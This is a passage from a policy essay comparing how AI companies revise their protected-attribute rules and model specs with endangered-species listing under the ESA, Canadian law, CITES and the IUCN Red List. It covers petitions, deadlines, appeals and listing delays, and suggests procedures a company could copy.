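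The researchers used two methods to turn these gaps into proposed rules. In the first, a model drafted changes and tested which ones brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, then used a model to check whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed subtler things than the model did, such as how much participants would care about indirect signs of suicidal intent, but one person can't read a million people's answers. Staff then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that a single conversation wouldn't reveal.

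OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) describes one of the changes that OpenAI adopted and two proposals that it didn't:

- **Political content for a broad audience (adopted):** The spec already allowed general persuasive content if it didn't exploit people's particular characteristics. The new wording made clear that this applied whatever the topic, including content about a specific politician or party.
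- **Political content tailored to individuals or groups (not adopted):** Many participants wanted more of it, but OpenAI considered the risk of large-scale individual targeting too great.
- **Erotica for consenting adults (deferred):** A large share of participants supported it and OpenAI agreed in principle, but wanted more research and product work first.

In October 2025 OpenAI said it would allow erotica, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the decision against critics, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (2025). By March 2026 the company was retreating. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) reports that tests had run into problems, including trouble removing references to incest and bestiality, and that OpenAI was concentrating on business customers. Participants got a published reason for the delay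 to the erotica proposal, but later decisions also depended on the company's commercial plans, which no survey of model behavior would have covered.

OpenAI published reasons for the proposals it turned down, which its feedback forms don't offer. But unlike a petition, the exercise was limited to questions the company chose, so a participant who wanted to raise caste discrimination needed a prompt about it. OpenAI also acknowledges that it didn't ask participants afterward whether the proposed rules matched what they had meant.

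Small groups had little chance of being heard. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released participants' criteria for 986 prompts, with an average of about 17 people rating or writing criteria for each. Suppose that one person in a hundred grew up in care. If OpenAI assigned prompts at random, about 84% of them (0.99^17) would have reached nobody with that experience. Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter set with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, but warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

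Even so, the survey produced some useful wording. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Under the shorter set of criteria, the model should warn about the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, and not encourage men-only job advertising "or coded equivalents". A rule like that would cover the landlord who uses postcodes to keep out Catholics. In a follow-up with 982 people, 297 of them new, participants preferred the reply that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The criteria therefore predict people's preferences, but only roughly.

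### What Anthropic offers

Anthropic lets users rate replies and report harmful outputs by email. User feedback can also change the usage policy, as it did in 2025, when Anthropic loosened its rules on political content. But Anthropic has no public procedure for proposing a new protected attribute, and it has not publicly committed to answering people who propose one.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write principles for an AI model. This was closer to a petition than OpenAI's survey was, because participants could add their own statements as well as vote on other people's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, kept those with support across groups with different opinions, and trained a research model on the result.

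Anthropic took one idea further. When it released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights, which it credited to this research. Members of the public had in effect proposed an entry, and the company had adopted it. But Anthropic didn't add disability to the discrimination clause of its usage policy until November 2026. Perhaps nobody passed the suggestion on to the people who write that policy, or perhaps they had reasons for waiting. If a petition had been filed for each document, there would be a record of the reason for the delay.

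The method also has a built-in weakness when used for protected lists. It requires support across groups, which keeps out statements that divide people, and some new entries are bound to divide them. When Seattle considered adding caste to its anti-discrimination law, Dalit activists campaigned for the change, while some Hindu organizations argued that it would unfairly single out South Asians. The ESA's comment period gives both sides a chance to answer each other before the decision, unlike a private feedback form, where opponents may not even know about the proposal.

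### Whether companies owe anyone an answer

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has committed to reply to outsiders who propose an entry, to do so by a deadline, or to give reasons for a refusal, and no other large AI developer appears to have done so. There is also little outside standard to hold them to. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that little independent guidance exists even on how to write model specs.

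Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have to describe the principles their models should follow, how the models should rank those principles, and the topics on which they should refuse, according to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. This information goes into reports that help the EU's AI Office assess whether the company is controlling serious risks, but a charity gets no right to propose a change.

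Meta has accepted a firmer duty for its social networks. It has committed to respond publicly within 60 days when the Oversight Board, a body it created to review its content decisions, recommends a change to its rules. Users can appeal to the board, though it takes up only a tiny share of cases. Meta may reject the board's recommendations, but it must do so publicly, so a group that lost can read the reasons and decide whether to try again.

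## Who decides, and how a decision can be challenged

The people who judge whether a trait belongs on an AI company's protected list work for that company, which will bear the burden of protecting the trait. Conservation bodies have used four ways of dividing up the work of assessing the evidence and deciding what to list.

| System | Who assesses | Who decides | Can cost count against listing? | What the losers can do |
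|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESA | A federal agency | The same agency | No | Sue over the decision or a missed deadline |
| Canada's Species at Risk Act | An independent committee | The federal cabinet | Yes | Contest the published reasons, in politics or in court |
| CITES | The government making the proposal, with outside scientific advice | Two-thirds of the governments voting | Not under the criteria, but nobody polices the votes | Reopen the debate, try again in a few years, or opt out |
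| IUCN Red List | Scientists | Scientists | No | Petition against the assessment |

### Suing the agency under the ESA

The Fish and Wildlife Service handles both the assessment and the listing decision for most American species. Its biologists review the studies and draft the rule, and political appointees at the Interior Department can pressure them at either stage. Federal judges are the main outside check.

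People with a stake in the outcome can sue over the decision itself. After the agency listed the polar bear as threatened in 2008, Alaska and several hunting groups sued to get the bear off the list, and the Center for Biological Diversity sued to have it listed as endangered. A judge rejected both sets of claims in 2011, and an appeals court upheld the listing in 2013. Judges in such cases ask whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and explained itself rationally, and neither court made its own assessment of how much danger the bear was in. If an agency falls short, judges usually tell it to decide again.

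A deadline suit is much simpler. The plaintiff only has to show that the law set a date and the agency missed it. The judge then orders a decision by a new date, but the agency can still decide not to protect the species. The agency has argued that Congress gives it too little money to meet every deadline. In *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt* (1999), a case about habitat for a minnow in the Rio Grande, a federal appeals court held that a lack of money did not excuse missing a deadline.

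The agency still has a reasonable complaint that these suits can override its priorities. If its biologists think a mussel needs attention first but a campaign group sues over a butterfly, staff have to work on the butterfly. *Endless War or End This War?* (Jesup, 2013) covers this history from the perspective of an Interior Department lawyer, including a moratorium on listings in the 1990s. The agency then wrote guidance on which overdue species to deal with first, but courts could enforce the Act's deadlines regardless.

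By 2010 there were so many deadline suits that a judicial panel assigned a group of them to one judge in Washington, D.C. In 2011 the agency settled with WildEarth Guardians and the Center for Biological Diversity. It promised to decide by September 2016 on 251 species on its waiting list, without the option of answering "warranted but precluded." It also accepted dates for earlier findings on hundreds of other species. In return, the groups accepted limits on their petitions or lawsuits. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order Granting Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Agreement* dismissed the Center's claims.

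The settlements set deadlines for the agency but let it decide whether to list each species. In September 2015, it decided on schedule not to list the greater sage-grouse, a bird whose range is also used by ranchers and oil and gas companies.

People who opposed new listings had no part in these talks. Safari Club International, a hunters' group, tried to join the case to keep three hunted species on the waiting list, but an appeals court refused in 2013 because the law gave the club no right to a delay. Critics call such deals "sue and settle", and they have a point, since two campaign groups and the government's lawyers drew up a schedule that occupied the listing staff for years. But landowners could still comment on every proposed rule and sue over every final one. Tutchton, who negotiated for WildEarth Guardians, considers the settlement a success. Lawsuits continued, despite the hopeful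 title of a seminar recorded in the U.S. Department of the Interior's *An End to the Listing Wars?*

The latest suit concerns the eastern hellbender, a giant salamander. On November 16, 2026, the Center for Biological Diversity expanded it beyond missed deadlines to allege that the Fish and Wildlife Service has an unannounced policy of not finalizing new protections. The group's *Lawsuit Challenges Alleged Trump Policy Against Protecting Wildlife Under Endangered Species Act* (2026) counts three species listed in nearly two years, all under court order, compared with an average of 34 a year since 1973. The group wants the court to strike down the policy and order the overdue rules.

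The government describes its approach differently. It had planned to add the monarch butterfly by the end of 2025, then reclassified the decision as a "long-term action". In the Associated Press' *Trump administration delays decision on federal protections for monarch butterflies*, an agency spokesperson defended a regulatory approach that is "transparent, predictable and grounded in sound science". Interior Secretary Doug Burgum argues that the whole system puts regulation ahead of innovation. He compared the list to the Hotel California because species enter and never leave, according to Inside Climate News' *The Trump Administration Dismisses the Endangered Species List as 'Hotel California.'*

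Two weeks after the Center for Biological Diversity expanded its suit, the agency proposed protection for six more species, including Blanding's turtle, according to the group's *Six Imperiled Species Proposed for Endangered Species Act Protections* (2026). Staff could hardly have prepared six proposals in two weeks, so they must have started earlier. That is evidence against a complete freeze, but not against the policy the Center alleges, which concerns final rules.

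The Center has a strong case on the individual deadlines, but its challenge to the policy is harder to win. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that people can sue an agency for failing to take a specific action that the law requires, but can't have a judge supervise a whole program. A low number of listings also doesn't prove that anyone gave an order. The agency added just 22 species during Trump's first term, according to Baumhardt's *Record low number of threatened species get new protections under Trump*. Still, campaigners could count the listings and compare them with the deadlines, because the agency has to publish its proposals and final rules.

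### Canada's cabinet can say no

Canadian law lets ministers openly refuse to list a species, so they don't need an unannounced policy for doing so. A committee called COSEWIC first assesses the species. Its members come from government, universities, Aboriginal organizations, campaign groups and business. Under the *Species at Risk Act*, the cabinet can then list the species, refuse to list it, or send the assessment back for more information. The environment minister must publish the reasons for refusing or sending the assessment back. If the cabinet does nothing for nine months, the minister must list the species as the committee assessed it.

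The Government of Canada's *Species at Risk Act: Report to Parliament* (2005) explains that this arrangement lets scientists give fully independent advice while elected officials, whom voters can hold accountable, make the decisions that affect Canadians. COSEWIC doesn't have to soften its assessment of a fish to protect a fishing town, because ministers can consider the effects on the town separately.

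Canada's cabinet has often declined to list species for protection. In January 2005 it refused to list two populations of sockeye salmon in British Columbia because of the cost to the fishing industry. The fish swim among more plentiful sockeye, so crews can't easily avoid catching them. That month's *Order Giving Notice of Decisions not to add Certain Species* (2005) also sent the speckled dace, a small river fish, back to COSEWIC, the committee that assesses species at risk. In 2011 the cabinet refused to list two Pacific rockfish and a snail from Lake Winnipeg, again with published reasons, in a second *Order Giving Notice of Decisions Not to Add Certain Species* (2011).

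The government declined to list 33 of the species and populations that COSEWIC recommended between 2003 and 2007, and 28 of them were mammals or fish, according to Current Results' *Species That Are Endangered Yet Unprotected in Canada*. That figure alone doesn't show a bias, since it leaves out how many mammals and fish COSEWIC had recommended. Scott Findlay and colleagues (2009) avoided this problem by comparing accepted and refused species up to the end of 2006. They found that the government was less likely to list a species if people harvested it, if it lived in the north, especially Nunavut, or if the federal fisheries department was responsible for it. The government was also less likely to list species found mostly or entirely in Canada, even though no other country could save them.

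*Assessing species at risk legislation across Canadian provinces and territories* (2024) calls federal species listing politically and economically biased. But Parliament meant ministers to consider costs, so they were always likely to refuse to list species that are expensive to protect. The role the paper describes for Fisheries and Oceans Canada is harder to defend, because the department manages commercial fishing and also advises on whether to list fish. Its *Species at Risk Act Listing Policy* even has a separate directive for "Do Not List" advice. An AI company is in much the same position, because it judges proposals that would restrict its own business.

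The government can also put off the nine-month deadline by waiting to pass an assessment on to the cabinet. The nine months begin when the cabinet formally receives the assessment, not when COSEWIC delivers it to the minister, as an official explained in testimony published by openparliament.ca.

### Votes and opt-outs under CITES

Governments at a CITES conference vote on each other's proposals and don't have to justify their votes. At Samarkand in 2025, the European Union and Panama proposed adding all freshwater eels to Appendix II. According to FishSec's *Proposal to list all Anguillid eels under Appendix II of CITES rejected* (2025), the European eel has been listed there for years, and the IUCN has graded it as critically endangered since 2008. The EU mainly argued that young eels of different species look so similar that smugglers can pass off a protected one as another.

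Japan called the proposal unscientific and "excessive", and African governments worried about the paperwork, according to eNCA's *Wildlife trade body rejects new eel protections*. Other opponents said that some eel populations were healthy, that inspectors could use rapid identification tests, and that fishing communities would suffer. The proposal got 35 votes, with 100 against and 8 abstentions. It needed 90, which is two-thirds of the votes cast when abstentions are excluded.

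A delegate could have opposed the listing in good faith, because the argument for listing the look-alikes is much weaker if a quick test can tell the species apart. But nobody can check whether governments were persuaded more by the tests or by the eel trade, because they voted by secret ballot at Japan's request. Delegates used secret ballots for about a dozen listing votes at that conference, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 November* (2025). Delegates also brought up people's livelihoods, although decisions to amend the appendices don't take these into account by default, according to *A theory of change to improve conservation outcomes through CITES* (Challender, 't Sas-Rolfes and colleagues, 2025).

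Governments that lose in committee can ask the full conference to reopen the debate a few days later. Tajikistan did this for the striped hyena. Its proposal for Appendix I had won 75 votes to 47, or 61%, but needed two-thirds. The EU, Britain and others had said the hyena didn't meet the criteria. Several governments later said that delegates had overlooked local evidence, some of it published only in Russian. Tajikistan asked the full conference for Appendix II instead, and the conference agreed without a vote.

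Reopening a decision doesn't always improve the science behind it. The conference also agreed to list the rose hair tarantula on a second attempt, after its sponsors dropped 14 look-alike species from the proposal. Britain, Japan, Monaco and Canada said the spider still didn't meet the biological criteria, but chose not to block the listing. Guggul, an Asian tree tapped for resin, was listed on its second attempt by 79 votes to 39, and would have failed if one supporter had voted no instead.

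A government that still objects can file a reservation within 90 days of the conference. According to the Congressional Research Service, the other parties then treat it as a non-member for trade in that species, though it stays bound by every other entry. Iceland and Japan both have reservations on fin whales, which is how Icelandic companies have legally sold whale meat to Japan. Reservations probably keep some countries in the treaty that would otherwise leave, but they exempt the governments whose trade matters most. They are still public, so anyone can look up Iceland's 23 reservations, all for marine species.

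### A lobby group against a monkey's grade

The scientists who grade species for the IUCN Red List don't need anyone's vote, and their grades have no legal force, but industry still pays attention to them. The National Association for Biomedical Research, a US lobby group for animal research, says the Red List "may influence policy decisions". In 2022 assessors moved the long-tailed macaque, a monkey that laboratories use to test drugs and vaccines, from vulnerable to endangered, and the association filed a petition against the new grade.

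Such petitions are rare. The IUCN's standards committee ruled on only one in 2023, according to an annual report from the IUCN (2024). The committee received the macaque petition in March 2024 and ruled in less than four months. In the ruling, the IUCN (2024) accepted several of the association's points:

- The assessors had put a macaque generation at about 14 years. The right figure was about 10, close to the petitioners' 9.
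- They had reported a 50% decline over ten years in a Cambodian reserve, apparently by comparing the first and last counts. A curve fitted to all the counts gave just under 30%.
- They had used emotive words such as "insidious" and "ominous", which have no place in an assessment.

The committee nevertheless found enough evidence for the grade. A population that loses 28% in a decade has 72% left. If it keeps shrinking at that rate for three ten-year generations, 0.72 × 0.72 × 0.72, or about 37%, will remain. That 63% decline is well past the 50% threshold for endangered.

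The petitioners also cited the researchers in Cambodia, who had called the population "stable". The researchers used that word because only 71% of their repeated analyses showed a decline, and they required 95% before reporting one. The committee answered that a 95% rule guards mainly against false alarms, while a conservation grade must also guard against missing a real decline. Under the threshold formula, a 95% standard makes sense only if a false alarm does nineteen times as much harm as a missed decline.

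The committee gave the assessors eight months to submit a new version. If they didn't, or if the new version didn't pass review, the macaque would normally return to its old grade. In the meantime it stayed listed as endangered, with a label noting that the grade was under petition. The new assessment came out in October 2025 and kept the macaque listed as endangered. It reports an inferred population decline of 50% to 70% over the previous 30 years, according to Aarhus University.

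This procedure corrected mistakes without letting the monkey's economic value affect the result. But it isn't very independent. The committee that judges petitions also writes the guidelines for applying the criteria, and the lead author of the disputed assessment also led the new one. A separate petition alleged that the original authors had conflicts of interest, according to the National Association for Biomedical Research's *The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service Rejects Petition to List Long-Tailed Macaques*. The association lost its challenge to the assessment, which has no legal force, but the US agency had already turned down a request to protect the same monkey, and that decision did have legal force.

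### Meta's Oversight Board

AI companies combine more of these jobs than any of the conservation bodies do. OpenAI's staff, for example, write the model spec, judge the evidence for changing it and approve the result. They also work for a business that loses customers if the model refuses too much, whereas the Fish and Wildlife Service loses no revenue when it lists a species.

Meta has gone furthest toward letting outsiders judge its rules. Its Oversight Board, made up mostly of lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians, can overrule the company on individual posts, and Meta has promised to comply unless doing so would break the law. Meta funds the board through a trust, so it can't withdraw money already committed because it dislikes a decision.

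In January 2025 Meta narrowed its hateful conduct rules without going through the board. Besides permitting the insults about mental illness, it allowed users to argue that women should be kept out of military, police and teaching jobs, and that gay people should be too if the argument was based on religious belief. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that people should be able to say on its platforms what they could say on television or in Congress.

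The board responded in April, in its first decisions to consider the changes. It criticized Meta for announcing them hastily, outside its normal procedure, and without saying what it had done beforehand to assess their effect on human rights. It asked Meta to study how the changes affected LGBT people, to report on this every six months, and to remove the word "transgenderism" from its rules. Meta replied that it was assessing whether it could remove the word.

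Meta's Oversight Board got the company to answer criticism in public, but it had no power to restore the old rules, and the people who had lost protection didn't get it back. In two of the cases, a majority of the board agreed with Meta that the posts should stay up. Those posts were videos that objected to a transgender woman in a women's bathroom and a transgender girl in a girls' race.

A board like this would also have trouble finding the right cases at an AI company. Anyone who sees a hateful post on Facebook can report it and appeal. But when a letting agency uses a chatbot to help reject a tenant, the tenant never sees the conversation and may not know there was one. An AI company's board would need to take cases from people who can show how they were harmed but can't produce the chat.

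### The EU's list of high-risk uses

AI companies don't control the list of "high-risk" uses of AI in Annex III of the European Union's AI Act. The list covers uses in eight broad areas, such as sorting job applications and scoring people's credit. Companies that supply systems for these uses must manage the risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. The list protects people by naming uses instead of traits, but it needs updating for the same reasons as a list of traits does.

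Article 7 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, add a use to the list without a new law if the use falls within one of the eight areas and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of uses already listed. The Commission must consider eleven criteria, including how widely people use the system, whether it has already caused harm, whether those affected can opt out, how much weaker their position is, whether the result is easy to reverse, and what benefits the system brings.

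Annex III doesn't name tenant screening, though some screening tools may count as credit scoring. To add it, the Commission could argue that a rented home is an "essential private service", one of the eight areas. Applicants need somewhere to live, they have much less power than the agency, and a family that loses a flat can't easily get it back. Care leavers could help with the evidence, because the criteria include documented complaints to national authorities and harm that falls mainly on one group. A risky use outside the eight areas would need new legislation.

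Because the Commission compares a new use with existing entries, it doesn't have to say how much risk is too much in general. But Article 7 doesn't make clear whether the new use must be as risky as the least risky entry or a typical one, and the outcome of a close case could depend on the answer.

The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block an addition to the list within three months. A company that the change directly affects can also ask the EU's courts to annul it. A charity would find it very hard to sue the Commission for failing to add something, whereas someone who petitions under the US Endangered Species Act can sue if the agency doesn't respond.

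Legislators can also delay the duties attached to the list without changing the list itself. The duties for the listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but the EU agreed that year to postpone them until December 2027. Adding tenant screening to the list would do little for tenants during those sixteen months.

### What a company could copy

An AI company could now set up its own version of COSEWIC, an outside panel that assesses proposed traits and publishes its findings. The company could still refuse a proposal if it gave its reasons. This would work better than having the panel weigh the company's costs too, because readers could see whether the company refused because of the evidence or the money. Funding the panel in advance, as Meta does with its Oversight Board, would make it harder for the company to punish the panel for an unwelcome finding.

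Canada's nine-month rule would make such a promise much stronger. If executives didn't answer in time, the panel's recommendation would take effect. The nine months should start on the day the panel publishes its report, so that nobody can delay the deadline by leaving the report unopened.

The IUCN's way of handling errors would also be easy to adopt. A business that thinks the panel misread a survey could challenge the finding. The entry would stay in force with a label, and would lapse if the panel couldn't correct the evidence. Companies could also use reservations, as CITES does, by agreeing on a common list and each publishing the entries they reject. Competition lawyers would have to review such an agreement first. But a company that publicly refused to protect people from caste discrimination would face questions that it can now avoid by not mentioning caste.

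None of this gives an outsider a way to force the company to keep its promises. The company could ignore the panel, or abolish it once the money ran out. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might act against one that promised to answer every petition and then didn't. But the commission chooses its own cases, and a charity couldn't make it take this one. A right to sue over a missed deadline would have to come from legislation or from a contract the company chose to sign.

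Outsiders would also need help from a court or regulator to prove that a company had an unannounced policy like the one alleged at the Fish and Wildlife Service. Researchers can find some evidence themselves by sending a model pairs of requests that differ only in the trait they target. But they can't see the instructions given to staff who review accounts, or how often those staff let a violation pass. In a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to hand over such records, and a regulator could demand them if a law gave it the power.

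## How long listing takes, and why

Species on the ESA list typically waited about a decade for listing, although the law allows roughly two years from petition to final rule. An AI company can rewrite its list in a day, but people may still wait years for protection. Disability, for example, was missing from Anthropic's discrimination clause for more than three years.

### Waits under the ESA

*Taxa, petitioning agency, and lawsuits affect time spent awaiting listing* (Puckett, Kesler and Greenwald, 2016) uses data from 1973 to 2014 to measure how long 1,338 species spent under review before the agencies listed them. The median wait was 12.1 years. Plants and invertebrates waited longer than vertebrates.

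In 1975 the Smithsonian Institution gave Congress the names of more than 3,000 plants that might need protection, and the Fish and Wildlife Service proposed about 1,700 plants for listing the next year. Congress then ordered the agency to withdraw proposals that were more than two years old, so in 1979 the agency dropped the plants it had been too slow to list. Under Canada's nine-month rule, by contrast, a species is listed if the government misses the deadline.

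By the time someone sued over a proposed rule, the species had waited 4.19 years longer than species nobody sued over. For final rules, the difference was 0.70 years. Puckett and colleagues measured these waits up to the filing of the lawsuit, so the lawsuit can't have caused the extra delay.

One of the three researchers, Noah Greenwald, works for the Center for Biological Diversity, which files many such suits. A bigger problem is that the study includes only listed species. It leaves out those still waiting in 2014, some for decades, so it probably understates the delay. It also leaves out species that the agencies turned down, which may have been decided sooner.

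Eberhard, Wilcove and Dobson (2022), in *Too few, too late*, measured from the petition date and found shorter waits. The median was 5.9 years for species petitioned for in 1992–1999, 9.1 years for 2000–2009 and 3.0 years for 2010–2020. The last figure is low at least partly because the study ended before slower cases had finished. A species petitioned for in 2016 could appear in the data only if the agency listed it within about four years. The Center petitioned in 2010 for three Florida reptiles, a skink and two snakes, which joined the list only in July 2026, according to WLRN's *Three of the planet's rarest reptiles, found only in South Florida* (2026), so the 2010–2020 median leaves out their 16-year waits.

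Eberhard and colleagues suggest that waits fell because fewer petitions came in, and they count 26 for 2010–2020. But the Center's 2010 petition for the Southeast alone covered 404 species, so the 26 must be the species that had already completed the listing process. A large number of petitions may well slow the process for every species, but these figures can't show that.

Their data on population sizes are more reliable. An earlier study had found that species listed in 1985–1991 had median populations of 1,075 for vertebrates, 999 for invertebrates, and fewer than 120 for plants at the time of listing. Eberhard and colleagues repeated the count for 1992–2020, with figures for 602 of the 970 species listed, and found no significant change. Where the agency gave a range, they used the highest figure, so the real populations were probably smaller. Waiting for a decision doesn't fully explain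 these low numbers. They suspect that most of these species had become rare well before 1992 and that the agency was working through an old backlog.

### Waits under CITES

Measuring a delay means choosing the date on which there was good reason to act. The economist Eyal Frank and the ecologist David Wilcove used the date when the IUCN Red List identified a species as threatened by trade. Of the 958 such species they studied in 2019, 28% had no protection under CITES.

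They also found that 62% had either waited up to 19 years for protection or were still waiting, some after 24 years. Princeton University's *Delays in Banning Wildlife Trade Put Hundreds of Species at Risk* (2019) summarizes this as two-thirds of species waiting "close to or more than two decades". That is misleading because those are the longest waits, not the typical ones. Another 36% had CITES protection before they appeared on the Red List. Governments may have known something the IUCN didn't, or the IUCN may have been short of assessors.

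In *Don't overlook CITES criteria*, Challender, Hoffmann and colleagues objected to calling the unprotected species a backlog. The Red List may link a species to international trade even if trade is a minor threat. If farmers are draining a frog's ponds and dealers export a few frogs as pets, a trade ban won't help the frog much. Such a species may not meet the CITES criteria, in which case its listing isn't overdue.

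Challender and other colleagues criticized the study again in a 2021 paper. Frank and Wilcove (2022) replied in *Challender et al. (2021) misinterpret the recommendations regarding an IUCN-CITES interface*, quoting the treaty, which reserves Appendix I for species threatened with extinction that "are or may be affected by trade". Trade doesn't have to be the main threat. They also denied wanting every such species to go straight to a vote, though they would like the process to become nearly automatic over time. The treaty's wording supports them on Appendix I, but less so on Appendix II, where most entries are, because the parties need grounds for thinking that the trade itself needs regulating before they list a species there.

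The critics later made their own count in *Identifying species likely threatened by international trade on the IUCN Red List* (Challender, Cremona and colleagues, 2023). They started with 38,245 species that were threatened or close to it and looked in each assessment for signs that international trade was a likely threat. They found 2,211 species likely threatened by trade, of which 904 (41%) weren't in CITES. Using a method designed to answer the objection, they had found a larger gap than Frank and Wilcove did. The data came from 2020, and some of the gap has closed since then because the parties added many sharks in 2022. The count doesn't show how long the 904 species had been waiting or whether each would meet the criteria.

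### Why the American queue moves slowly

For decades many species got stuck at "warranted but precluded". The agency calls these species candidates and ranks them from 1 to 12, first by how severe the threats are, then by how immediate they are, and then by how distinctive the species is. The only member of a genus ranks ahead of an ordinary species, and a full species ranks ahead of a subspecies. The monarch butterfly had a rank of 8.

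This explains much less of the delay now. *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Review of Species That Are Candidates* (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, 2025) lists only 16 candidates as of September 2024, all of which live outside the United States, according to *How many species in the United States warrant consideration* (Greenwald, Kemppinen and colleagues, 2026). When the Service finds that a species qualifies, it now tries to propose a listing right away, so more of the wait for American species comes before the agency has decided whether they qualify. That is arguably worse for them, because a "precluded" finding at least put on record that the species deserved protection.

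The pace of listing also depends on funding. Puckett and colleagues found that from 1983 to 2014 the agency listed more species when its listing budget was larger. Adjusted for inflation, that budget peaked at $25.9 million in 2010 and had fallen to $20.1 million by 2020, according to Eberhard and colleagues.

Presidents also make a difference, and not only through the budget. Puckett and colleagues still found an effect of policy periods, which roughly matched administrations, after they accounted for funding. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Protects Fewest Species Ever Under Endangered Species Act* (2026) reports 521 listings under Clinton and 361 under Obama, or about 65 and 45 a year. Trump's first term produced between five and six a year. Eberhard and colleagues saw no clear relationship between funding and the party in power, so funding can't explain most of that difference.

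Since 2016 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service has published a workplan that schedules its decisions several years ahead, so that states and landowners can prepare and start helping species early. It sorts petitioned species into five priority bins, from critically imperiled species in Bin 1 to those with little data in Bin 5. But courts now set most of the dates. The *National Domestic Listing Workplan* (2026), published in July, schedules first decisions on 100 species for fiscal years 2026 to 2030, which end on September 30, and 88 of them have court-ordered dates. Of the 100 decisions, 93 are scheduled for the first three years, six for 2029 and one for 2030.

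The dates don't follow the bins closely. The only Bin 1 species in the plan is the Mazama newt of Crater Lake in Oregon, with a decision due in fiscal 2027. Five California land snails in Bin 5 had court-ordered dates in fiscal 2026. This supports the agency's complaint that lawsuits override its priorities. But only 12 species have dates that no court ordered, so it's hard to tell how many decisions the agency would make if nobody sued.

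### The slowdown of 2025 and 2026

The Center for Biological Diversity is suing the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service over the recent slowdown in listings, so its figures need checking against the agency's own records. Its main claim, that the second Trump administration has listed three species in nearly two years, appears to be right. The agency announced the listing of two Florida snakes in July (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, 2026), and a separate notice covers a skink (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, 2026). *Feds lists three Florida Keys reptiles as endangered* (Stevenson, 2026) confirms that these were the administration's first listings. By comparison, the agency's 2025 review shows final rules for at least 48 species over the two years to September 2024.

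All three listings came from a settlement that required decisions by July 16, 2026, as the Center for Biological Diversity's *11 South Florida Species Move Closer to Endangered Species Protection* explains, but the settlement left the outcome to the agency. The agency had proposed listing the skink as threatened, but after public comments and further analysis it chose endangered, the stronger category. At least in this case, the agency was willing to strengthen protection once it had to decide.

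The Center says the average since 1973 is 34 listings a year. Greenwald and colleagues, who work there, put it at 32. The difference is too small to matter here. They may have divided the 1,682 species now protected by the 52 years since the Act passed, which would leave out species that have since come off the list.

The Center also says the July workplan dropped decisions on 64 species. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *National Domestic Listing Workplan* (2024) had scheduled 120 first decisions for fiscal years 2026 to 2028, and 64 of those species are missing from the new plan. Some may be missing because the agency decided on them early. One of the Center's two examples, the pygmy rabbit, is among the 64. The other, the Florida manatee, is a poor example because the old plan scheduled its decision for 2024 and it is already protected as threatened.

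The Center's count of 39 missed findings in fiscal 2026 also seems to be based on the 2024 plan. The Center names the little brown bat, the golden-winged warbler and the Arizona toad, whose findings were all due that year under that plan. In July the agency moved the warbler and the toad to 2027 and left out the bat. An agency can avoid missing its targets by rewriting its schedule, so the 2024 plan is the fairer measure, though neither plan has the legal force of a deadline in the Act.

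The six species proposed on November 30 don't change this pattern much. Under the July plan, all six had court-ordered dates in the fiscal year that ended two months before they were proposed. In its 2024 plan, the agency had promised decisions on five by September 2024 and on the sixth, the Ferris' copper butterfly, a year later. According to the Center for Biological Diversity, the first petitions for these species date from 2007 to 2012, so they had waited 14 to 19 years for a proposal. If the agency meets the usual deadline, it will make its final decisions in late 2027.

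A choice by the new administration to list fewer species is a more likely explanation for the slowdown than budget cuts or staff losses, though staff losses may have mattered in 2025. The Department of the Interior's *Bureau Highlights* (2025) gives a listing budget of $22.0 million for 2024. *Bureau Highlights* (2026) gives the same figure for 2025, yet the new administration finalized no listings that year. The budget didn't fall until 2026, when it dropped to $14.0 million. Money could become a real obstacle soon, because the administration has asked for just $7.4 million for 2027. It asked for about the same for 2026, but Congress gave it nearly twice as much.

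### A rough calculation of the wait

It's possible to estimate an average wait from the length of a queue and the number of species that leave it each year. Let L be the number waiting, W the average wait in years, and λ the number that join each year. Imagine a queue that keeps a steady length and serves species in order. While one species waits W years, λW others join behind it, and when it reaches the front, those others make up the whole queue. So

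L = λW, and therefore W = L / λ

In a steady queue, as many species leave each year as join, so λ is the yearly number of both. Little's law holds for the average wait even if the agency takes species out of order. Deciding on the Mazama newt first would shorten its wait but make other species wait longer. To shorten the average wait, the agency has to make more decisions a year or let fewer species into the queue.

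If 400 species are waiting and 34 leave each year, the average wait is 400/34, or 11.8 years. This is close to the 12.1 years that Puckett and colleagues measured, but the match may well be chance, because 400 is a round guess. The Center says only that "hundreds" of species are waiting. The estimate also depends heavily on which species count as waiting.

| Who counts as waiting | Number | Wait at 34 exits a year |
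|---|---|---|
| Official candidates in September 2024 | 16 | About 6 months |
| Species awaiting a first decision in the July 2026 workplan | 100 | 3 years |
| A round guess for "hundreds" | 400 | 12 years |
| Other US species with documented threats | 2,204 | 65 years |

The last number comes from Greenwald and colleagues. They reviewed 4,518 species that the nonprofit NatureServe ranks as imperiled and picked out those with enough evidence of threats to pass the agency's first screening. Most of those have no listing petition, so they aren't in any legal queue.

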